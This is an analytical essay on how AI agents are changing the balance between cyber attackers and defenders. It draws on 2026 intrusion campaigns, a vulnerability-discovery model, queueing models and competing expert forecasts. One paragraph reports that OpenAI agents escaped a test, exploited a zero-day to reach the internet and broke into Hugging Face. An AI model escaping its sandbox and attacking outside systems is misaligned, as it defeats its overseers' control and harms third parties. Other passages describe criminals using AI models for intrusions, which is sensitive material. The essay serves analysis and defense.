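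Ten months later, Rudis's company documented the PaperCut campaign. Rudis was right that the methods were familiar, and Blackpoint found the same. The rest of the argument looks weaker now. The cost of skilled labor limited most attackers, so a large fall in that cost matters even if every method is old. The PaperCut operator also used a kind of model that anyone can download, so there is no obvious reason for the fraction to stay tiny.

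### An operator who did better by hand

A third case comes from Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. It studied a Chinese-speaking operator who also used a DeepSeek model and tried to break into more than 460 targets in 2026. The operator's AI agent compromised none of them on its own. Working manually, the operator stole data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 systems.

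In its longest recorded attempt, in May, the agent gave up on one product because few organizations used it and picked another with 25,209 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these, examined around 40 and found three with a vulnerable version. Only one of the three had the kind of web form the exploit needed, and all its forms of that kind required a login, so the exploit was useless. A scan of more than 50 others found no better candidates.

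The choice of flaw probably explains much of the difference from PaperCut. An attacker could reach the PaperCut flaws without logging in, while the flaws this agent chose worked only if the owner had configured the software in an unusual way. The PaperCut agents also practiced on their own copy of the software first. None of the targets this agent examined had the weaker settings it needed. Unit 42 calls the margin of failure narrow because the attack would have succeeded against targets with those settings, but the same could be said of almost any failed attack.

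### Discovery and skill

The PaperCut operator didn't need to find vulnerabilities, because the software's maker had just published two. The campaign therefore shows how much damage an attacker can do without finding new ones, but not whether finding them is still a limit. Other cases from 2026 suggest that this limit has loosened.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking group that had Claude search security products and network equipment for flaws around the clock. Two of the group's members were undergraduates. One of its searches produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group used its own test machines to confirm several zero-days in a major security product. In a separate case, a lone French-speaking activist used Claude to develop an exploit for an undocumented flaw and got into at least four websites.

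The clearest example came in July 2026, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributes the attack "end to end" to an autonomous system of AI agents, which the company detected largely with its own AI. The agents turned out to belong to OpenAI, not to criminals, and had escaped from a test. Fortune (2026) reports that they got onto the internet by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability in another company's software, which that company has since fixed.

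The need for skill fell further than any other limit. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes an attacker who gave vague instructions and left the agents to work out the rest. Researchers at OALABS recovered more than 1,000 of the attacker's sessions, which document break-ins at at least 14 companies. A year or two earlier, someone with so little knowledge would have depended on a kit of old exploits.

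Researchers disagree about whether an attacker's prior skill still matters. Cisco's threat research group, Talos, examined logs that attackers had left behind and concluded that an attacker's own skill largely determines what AI can add. Novices produced working programs but could not improve them, while experts built pipelines that produced zero-days. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) scored 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity and found only a weak correlation, 0.28, between an account holder's technical sophistication and the rest of the risk score.

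Cisco Talos judged what attackers managed to build, whereas the risk score measures how worrying their use of AI was, whether or not an attack succeeded. The case of the 14 companies suggests that a beginner can now break in, but Cisco Talos's evidence suggests that an expert with the same model will still get much further.

### Access, patching and payoff

The PaperCut servers were easy to reach because they were on the public internet, which anyone can scan. The agents reduced the work of deciding which servers to try, and each attempt took so little effort that the operator hardly had to choose. A skilled intruder would seldom have spent an afternoon on an American high school, but seven minutes of an agent's time may be worthwhile. This is some of the first direct evidence that small victims are losing the protection they had when attacking them was unprofitable, although worms and other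 indiscriminate attacks hit schools long before AI.

Getting deeper inside a network remained more of an obstacle, as the 12 takeovers show. Until recently, fewer attackers had tried to use AI for this. Of the 832 banned accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, only 54 (6.5%) had used it to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. Their data end in March 2026, five months before the PaperCut campaign.

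Patching still worked, but owners had less time. A server whose owner had installed the fix by August 31 was safe from this operator. An owner who noticed the flaw on the day of the advisory and took nine days to fix it, the median in Qualys's data, would have been exposed for at least five days. If the exploit had taken 22 days to write, as it typically did for BUSBY's experts, the same owner would have finished almost two weeks before it was ready. The operator's late start caused most of the four-day delay. An operator who had started on August 27 could have begun breaking in that evening. Some of the takeovers were also possible because owners had left old flaws unpatched. The agents had several routes to full control, one of which relied on Windows flaws from 2021.

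Of these limits, getting paid has the least evidence of change. GreyNoise could not tell whether the PaperCut operator meant to steal data, demand ransoms or sell the access. At an assumed $500 for each organization, selling access to all 395 would bring in about $200,000. But access to schools might sell for less, and GreyNoise was already working with other companies to warn the victims. In the case of the 14 companies, the agents estimated what the stolen data was worth, but the logs contain no sign that the attacker made any money.

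Experienced criminals have a better chance of getting paid. Anthropic describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. In about 34 hours, one extracted more than 2,100 sets of login tokens belonging to over 40 companies, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that it was also extorting. Anthropic doesn't report how much any of the victims paid in ransom. Spies don't need a ransom, because they want the data itself. A Russian espionage operation in the same report took mail from at least eight organizations.

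Some of these attackers didn't pay for computing either. The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only stolen access keys to AI services, and ShinyHunters affiliates switched to their victims' keys when they found them. Botnet operators had long used other people's computers for free, but stolen AI keys also give attackers free skilled work until the owner notices the charges.

### What investigators could see

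These cases are a poor sample of AI-run attacks, because most of them came to light through a mistake.

| Case | Targets attempted | Confirmed break-ins | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCut | 517 queued on September 1 | at least 440 | GreyNoise's monitoring and files the operator exposed |
| Espionage campaign of 2025 | about 30 | a handful | Anthropic's records of Claude use |
| Operator studied by Unit 42 | more than 460 | 14, all manual | files the agent exposed |
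| Chinese-speaking group with two students | about 50 | at least 3 | Anthropic's records of Claude use |
| Low-skilled attacker | unknown | at least 14 | logs left on a hijacked server |
| "Bissa scanner" | unknown | more than 900 | an exposed server |

The last case, from iTnews' *Attacker embeds Claude Code in mass credential harvesting op*, is an operation that harvested passwords and other credentials with help from an AI coding assistant. Investigators learned the details of four of the six cases because an operator or an agent had left files where others could read them. A careful attacker who keeps a model on private machines may never appear in such a table, so the table understates what the best attackers can do.

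Unreported failures bias the evidence in the other direction. If a hundred people tried something like the PaperCut campaign that month and 99 failed, security companies would mostly have written about the one who succeeded. So the 440 break-ins don't show how often an operator with agents succeeds. Anthropic says its cases "aren't typical misuse", and it can see only what people do with Claude. Security companies also sell protection against the attacks they describe.

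Trends are hard to interpret for similar reasons. The share of banned accounts that Guru and colleagues rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyze, and they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise.

Sometimes investigators can't establish that AI was involved. GreyNoise's *99 IPs but a C2 ain't one* describes an attacker who had broken into firewall management servers at at least 22 organizations by early November 2026. GreyNoise believes the attacker used AI agents, partly because of odd delays and repeated steps, but it also saw a person typing commands. It could not determine when or how the attacker first got in. It could no longer observe the operation after about November 2, and it expects that the attacker still has access.

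## Who gains when both sides get more computing power

The PaperCut operator's agents broke into schools using a model that anyone, including those schools, can download. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that when attackers and defenders both get twice as much computing power, the gains often don't cancel out. In the paper's model of the search for vulnerabilities, equal growth on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later.

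### Gaps in a border

The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to offset a given amount of spending by an attacker. Military writers often treat it as a fixed ratio, as in the old rule that an invader needs three times the defender's strength at the point of attack. If the ratio is fixed, doubling both armies does not change which side has the advantage.

Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford University, let the ratio change with the size of the armies. A country that can guard only half its border is only a little safer, because the invader will attack the other half. If both armies double, the defender can guard the whole border. They give the example of France, which had not extended the fortified Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. Germany took advantage of this in 1940.

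Suppose a program has a fixed number of vulnerabilities, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently. The attacker can use a vulnerability as a zero-day only if the defender hasn't found it. While both search only a little, they seldom find the same ones, so more searching by both gives the attacker more to use. Once both search a lot, the defender has already found most of what the attacker finds.

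Adding resources to both sides doesn't help the defender in every kind of conflict. If each interceptor stops its missile 90% of the time, 100 missiles against 100 interceptors produce 10 hits on a ship, and 200 against 200 produce 20. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever launch enough interceptors to block every path. Phishing, which they left for later work, probably follows the same pattern as the missiles. If a filter stops 99% of deceptive messages, doubling the messages doubles the number that get through, even if the mail provider doubles its filtering computers to keep up. The rest of the model applies only to attacks through software flaws.

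### The share that attackers can use

Let *x* be the share of all vulnerabilities that each side finds, and *q* the share of the defenders' finds that owners patch in time. Attackers find a given vulnerability with probability *x*. The chance that defenders have also found it and patched it in time is *qx*. The share of all vulnerabilities that attackers can use is therefore

*x*(1 − *qx*).

Garfinkel and Dafoe's own model is the case where *q* = 1.

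| Share each side finds | Usable if *q* = 100% | Usable if *q* = 80% | Usable if *q* = 50% | Usable if *q* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 25% | 19% | 20% | 22% | 24% |
| 50% | 25% | 30% | 38% | 45% |
| 75% | 19% | 30% | 47% | 64% |
| 90% | 9% | 25% | 49.5% | 74% |
| 100% | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |

With perfect patching, the share of vulnerabilities that attackers can use peaks at 25%, when each side finds half of them, and falls to zero when each side finds them all. In general, the share peaks when the fraction each side finds, *x*, equals 1/(2*q*), where *q* is the fraction of defenders' finds that owners patch in time. If *q* is one half or less, better searching on both sides always gives attackers more to use, because 1/(2*q*) is then at least 100%.

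The value of *q* depends on how fast attackers write exploits as well as how fast owners patch. In Qualys's data, the median time to fix a flaw on a machine was nine days, so an attacker who needs nine days to write an exploit faces a *q* of about one half. For a team that needs 22 days, *q* is higher, and for an AI agent that finishes in an afternoon, it is much lower. AI can therefore push *q* below the critical value even if owners patch as fast as before.

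The formula also leaves out Rescorla's objection that a patch reveals the flaw to attackers. If every late patch hands them a usable flaw, their total becomes

*x*(1 − *x*) + *x*(1 − *q*).

In this version, when both sides find half of the vulnerabilities and owners patch half of the defenders' finds in time, attackers can use 50% of the vulnerabilities instead of 38%. When *q* is one half, more searching eventually helps defenders, but it only lowers the attackers' share from a peak of 56% to 50%.

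Reducing the share of vulnerabilities that attackers can use may not prevent many break-ins, because one is often enough. Suppose a program has ten vulnerabilities, and attackers have an independent 25% chance of being able to use each one. The chance that they can use at least one is 94%. If the chance for each falls to 9%, the chance that they can use at least one is still 61%.

### Shared finds, source code and early testing

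The two searches may not be independent. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that the rise and fall still occurs if the two sides' finds overlap more than chance would predict, and that more overlap helps the defender. Suppose both sides use the same AI model, so their searches always give the same result for half of the vulnerabilities but remain independent for the other half. With perfect patching, the attackers' peak drops from 25% to 12.5%. But attackers can avoid overlap by searching code that defenders have neglected. If each side finds half of the vulnerabilities, with none in common, attackers can use everything they found.

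One side may also find more vulnerabilities than the other. The maker of a closed program can read its source code, while outsiders usually have only the compiled version. If the maker finds 80% of the vulnerabilities and patches them all, attackers who find 20% are left with 4% of the total, compared with 16% if the maker had also found only 20%. Makers of open-source programs have no such advantage. The advantage is shrinking for makers of closed programs too, because Claude Mythos Preview could write Windows exploits without the source code.

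Testing before release helps most when patching is slow, because nobody has to install a patch for a flaw that never shipped. Suppose testing removes 80% of a program's vulnerabilities, each side later finds half of the rest, and *q* is one half. Attackers can then use 7.5% of the original vulnerabilities, compared with 38% without the testing. Testing before release does not help programs already in use.

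Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic model also assumes that the number of flaws found grows in proportion to effort, whereas each doubling of a fuzzing fleet adds only about as many bugs as the previous doubling did. If each doubling of effort added five percentage points to *x*, going from 50% to 90% would take 256 times as much computing. Reaching the safe end of the curve could therefore cost more than anyone would pay. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated searching would decisively favor defense only if defenders could find a large majority of the flaws in their systems, and find them faster than programmers add new ones.

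### Twice as fast on both sides

The formula leaves out time. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) includes it by treating unpatched vulnerabilities as a queue. If only attackers use AI, the average length of the queue grows substantially. If AI makes both attack and defense four times as fast, the average length stays the same, but successful attacks also happen four times as fast, so a company with the same number of open flaws would suffer four times as many a year.

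*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when attackers draw in other attackers. The number of attackers exploiting a flaw grows at the rate at which each one attracts others minus the rate at which each one finishes and leaves. Defenders must discover flaws at a rate higher than this growth rate, and their spare patching capacity (the rate at which they can patch minus the rate at which new flaws arrive) must also exceed it. If either condition fails, the few flaws that stay open for a very long time attract so many attackers that the average number of exploits per flaw has no limit.

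Equal gains can make the first condition fail. Suppose each attacker attracts 2 others a month and leaves at a rate of 1.5, so the crowd grows at a rate of 0.5. Defenders discover flaws at a rate of 1, which is fast enough. AI then doubles the rates at which attackers attract others and defenders discover flaws. The crowd now grows at 4 − 1.5 = 2.5, which is faster than the defenders' new discovery rate of 2.

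The unlimited average is partly a product of the mathematics, since the supply of attackers is finite. In a second version, where attackers gradually lose interest in an old flaw, the total stays finite. In both versions, a defender with a fixed amount of speed to divide between discovery and patching does best when the discovery rate equals the spare patching capacity. A company that buys a faster scanner but hires nobody to install patches has probably spent its money in the wrong place. Patching is also harder to speed up. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) points out that attackers can adapt in real time, while defenders must turn each discovery into a change that doesn't interrupt or break a running system.

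### Where the forecasts differ

Chauvin expects defenders to win the search for vulnerabilities in the long run, after a difficult 2026 and 2027. In terms of the formula, he thinks both sides used to search so little that they rarely found the same vulnerabilities, and that AI is moving *x* toward 100%. He guesses that AI and earlier tools have found 70% to 80% of the severe vulnerabilities in the code they reviewed, which would put *x* at about 75%. If owners patched everything in time, attackers could then use 19% of all vulnerabilities. But in 2025, owners fixed only 65% of the installations affected by flaws on CISA's list within 28 days. If *q* is 65%, attackers can use 38%, almost exactly the highest value the formula allows at that rate. Neither the 75% nor the 65% measures exactly what the model requires, so the result may be near the maximum by chance, but it fits his expectation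 of a bad period before the improvement.

Chauvin is more pessimistic about break-ins to live networks, where there is no fixed set of flaws that could run out. He thinks AI could make cybercrime cost vulnerable people perhaps ten times as much or more.

In *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, Jason Healey (2026) expects a return to the years of major worm outbreaks. Healey, now at Columbia University, was on the security team of an investment bank that disconnected from the internet for a week in January 2003 because of the Slammer worm. Attackers in those years needed little deception because nearly every computer had the same security flaws. Healey thinks AI will recreate those conditions by finding tens of thousands of flaws faster than anyone can patch them.

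His forecast amounts to a very low *q*. He cites an average of 243 days for organizations to patch a vulnerability, far longer than the nine-day median at Qualys. But a minority of machines that nobody ever updates can make an average that high. Many computers also update themselves now, which few did in 2003.

Healey grants that AI may eventually protect most systems, but he disagrees with Chauvin mainly about how long that will take and who will benefit. He expects the best protection to go first to a "security one percent" of rich, capable organizations and to customers of the largest AI companies. Factory equipment, medical devices, satellites and home routers would mostly go without it. Governments may also resist relying on a few American or Chinese companies for their defense. Murphy and Stone are similarly concerned about organizations with old software and few security staff.

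In *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, Breunig (2026) predicts that security will become a contest of budgets, much like Bitcoin mining. Breunig started from AISI's April test of Mythos Preview, which had by then completed the simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts. Each attempt used up to 100 million tokens and cost about $12,500, and results kept improving with more tokens. Breunig concluded that defenders have to use more tokens to find exploits than attackers will, and that the cost of staying safe depends on how much an exploit is worth. Users of a popular open-source program could share that cost, although its popularity would also make it a more valuable target.

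The test involved breaking into a network, so it is weak evidence about the cost of finding new flaws in well-tested software. The price is also out of date. In December, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run against a harder network cost $168, about 74 times less. If an exploit sells for $3 million, the proceeds would have paid for 240 attempts in April and nearly 18,000 in December. At such prices, the shortage of people to check and fix the flaws is likely to become a limit before the supply of tokens does.

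Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the database Redis, raised a more basic objection on his blog, antirez. A miner with enough computing power will eventually find a valid hash, but a weak model may never find a given bug, however often it runs. His example is an old flaw in OpenBSD's networking code. To recognize it, a model has to connect a missing check, a number that overflows, and a branch of the program that should never run in that situation. Weaker models sometimes report one of these parts without connecting it to the others. Sanfilippo concludes that the side with better models, and earlier access to them, will win.

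AISI's tests partly support each of them. Larger token budgets soon stopped helping older models, as Sanfilippo would expect, but kept helping newer ones, with diminishing returns. A better model can raise *x* suddenly. Defenders who get it first still need enough time to install the resulting patches before attackers catch up.

Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University doubts that a single forecast is possible. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025), Lohn collected nine common arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and asked how AI would affect each. The arguments for attackers include that they can choose when to strike and that defenders need tools that work reliably. Those for defenders include that they design the networks attackers have to cross and that an attack takes time. After adding 48 claims about the general character of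 cyber conflict, Lohn identified 44 likely effects of AI, some favoring attackers and some favoring defenders.

Lohn describes these judgments as preliminary. A list of effects also can't show which are large, and one big change, such as a collapse in the cost of skilled labor, could outweigh a dozen small ones. The list is still a useful check on the formula, which covers only finding and patching flaws. Backups, for example, make an attack less profitable without changing *x* or *q*.

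### What two expert panels concluded

Like Chauvin, the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) comes close to that view, predicting that AI will favor attackers in the near term because it compresses scouting, vulnerability discovery and deception into fewer steps. Checking alerts, coordinating a response and installing patches are harder to compress because several teams must cooperate and a mistake can interrupt important services. In the longer term, defenders could gain the advantage by running discovery, patching and monitoring continuously rather than occasionally. Galvin's *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) quotes Paul England, a co-author of the National Academies report, as saying that the central task is to shorten the interval between the two periods.

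That improvement depends on money and coordination. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research organization, also warned that advanced AI could give attackers a decisive advantage if the US government did not intervene. CNAS (2025) proposed clearer liability rules, among other measures.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, was more cautious about which side would gain. It found strong evidence that criminals and state-backed groups were using AI, but could not establish whether AI had increased the overall number or severity of attacks. Better detection could explain part of any observed increase. The report also noted that defenders in critical industries hesitate to adopt AI tools that nobody can certify as reliable, while attackers can tolerate failures.

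Some of its details are now out of date. It stated that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack from start to finish in the real world, but in July Hugging Face attributed one to AI agents. It also said AI lacked the numerical skill to break encryption, five months before Anthropic published the attack on HAWK. Its caution about cause and effect is still warranted, because the public counts of attacks remain difficult to compare.

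### What cybercrime costs

The most careful long-run comparison of cybercrime and defense costs comes from two surveys, in 2012 and 2019, by Ross Anderson of Cambridge University and colleagues. Clayton (2020), who coauthored both, gives rough per-person costs from the first. Tax and benefit fraud cost hundreds of dollars. Bank fraud and other frauds that had moved online cost tens of dollars, and purely online crimes cost about ten cents. Defenses cost about $100. The 2019 survey produced "pretty much the same result".

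By these figures, people spent about a thousand times as much on defenses as they lost to purely online crime. This ratio is weak evidence of a large advantage for attackers, because the same defenses also limit bank fraud and prevent crimes that would otherwise have happened. Households also spend more on locks than they lose to burglars. The more relevant finding is that the pattern barely changed in seven years, although *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (Anderson, Barton and colleagues, 2019) found that about half of all property crime was by then online.

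The surveys are a weaker test of cheap computing than they appear, because at Coyle and Hampton's rates of decline, the cost of ordinary processors only about halved between 2012 and 2019. The surveys also predate AI agents.

Losses are a poor measure of the balance between attackers and defenders because the amount of money online keeps growing. *The Changing Cost of Cybercrime* (2019), a summary on the Cambridge security group's blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, reports that payment fraud had doubled since the first survey but fallen slightly as a proportion of payments. Suppose thieves take one dollar of every thousand paid through a system. If payments grow tenfold, so do losses, even if the thieves' methods work no better than before.

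Dividing losses by the value of payments fixes only part of this. A richer system also gives thieves more for each successful attack, so attacks that used to be unprofitable become worthwhile. And if a bank's loss rate falls after it doubles its security budget, defense may still have become more expensive. A proper measure would compare what an attacker spends on a successful attack with what a defender spends to prevent one. Attackers rarely disclose what they spend, and Lohn notes that estimates of the cost of offensive operations differ by a factor of a million. According to the National Academies, nobody has yet developed a widely accepted way to track AI's effect on attack and defense.

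### The worm years and a claim of stability

Healey cites the researcher Tom Johansmeyer's estimate that worms caused more than $250 billion in losses, in 2025 dollars, between 1999 and 2004. That is over $40 billion a year, compared with the $1.25 billion that victims paid to ransomware gangs in 2023. The comparison exaggerates the difference because the ransomware figure excludes the cost of closed offices and rebuilt systems, which makes up most worm damage. Estimates of lost working time are also very rough. Most worm authors earned nothing, so these losses show how much harm attackers could do, not how much they gained.

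Maxwell Tabarrok argued in a 2023 essay, *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, that even very large improvements in technology tend to leave the balance about where it was. Computing seems to fit this pattern, since attackers and defenders both gained enormously and neither came to dominate. But the balance did shift over a shorter period. During the worm years, attackers had an advantage for about five years, and defenders ended it only after Microsoft's costly overhaul of Windows security. The balance can look stable over decades because the losing side spent heavily to recover.

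Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives another reason for doubt. If the balance depends on how much both sides invest, a long period of stability at low levels of searching is weak evidence of what will happen when AI multiplies the searching on both sides. Military history also includes clear shifts in the balance. For example, machine guns and barbed wire moved it toward defense before the First World War. Tabarrok's claim is a reasonable starting point for a new technology, but it provides little reassurance about the next five years.

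### Faster exploits, few additional intrusions

In the security company CrowdStrike's annual threat-hunting report, overall intrusion activity rose about 4% in the 12 months to June 30, 2026, compared with 27% in the previous year's report (SiliconANGLE, *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink*, 2026). If AI had already given attackers a large advantage, break-ins should be rising faster.

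The two percentages measure different things because earlier reports counted only intrusions in which a person was typing commands, while the latest one also includes automated attacks. If CrowdStrike added automated attacks to the new total but not to the old one, the number of hands-on intrusions may have risen by less than 4% or even fallen. If it recalculated both totals, 4% is a fair figure for the growth of both kinds combined. Either way, the figures don't show a sudden surge. CrowdStrike's explanation is that attackers are putting their time into fewer, more complex campaigns.

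CrowdStrike (2026) tracked attacks on flaws for which a demonstration exploit had been made public. From January to June, 88% of the exploitation it observed took place within 48 hours of the exploit's release. That release may come long after the patch, and the figure leaves out flaws that nobody attacked. Some of the early activity is also people trying out the published code. After the release of an exploit for a Linux flaw in April, about 94% of the events in the first day looked like such tests. CrowdStrike says fast exploitation began before the latest AI models, though it expects them to speed it up further.

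The number of intrusions can stay nearly flat even when attackers exploit vulnerabilities faster, if something else limits how many victims they can handle. An attacker who gets in on the first day instead of the tenth still has to explore the network and find a way to collect money. The total can also stay nearly flat while attackers change methods. Intrusions that began with a deceptive phone call doubled between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, and those don't depend on the supply of exploits.

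A count of intrusions also doesn't show how far each one spreads. On one day in May, a criminal group tampered with more than 300 software packages that other programs depend on, so one campaign could expose many companies. CrowdStrike mostly sees organizations that pay for professional monitoring, which are probably harder targets than the schools in the PaperCut campaign. That campaign began two months after the period ended, in a quarter when Beazley Security's count of ransomware incidents rose 38%.
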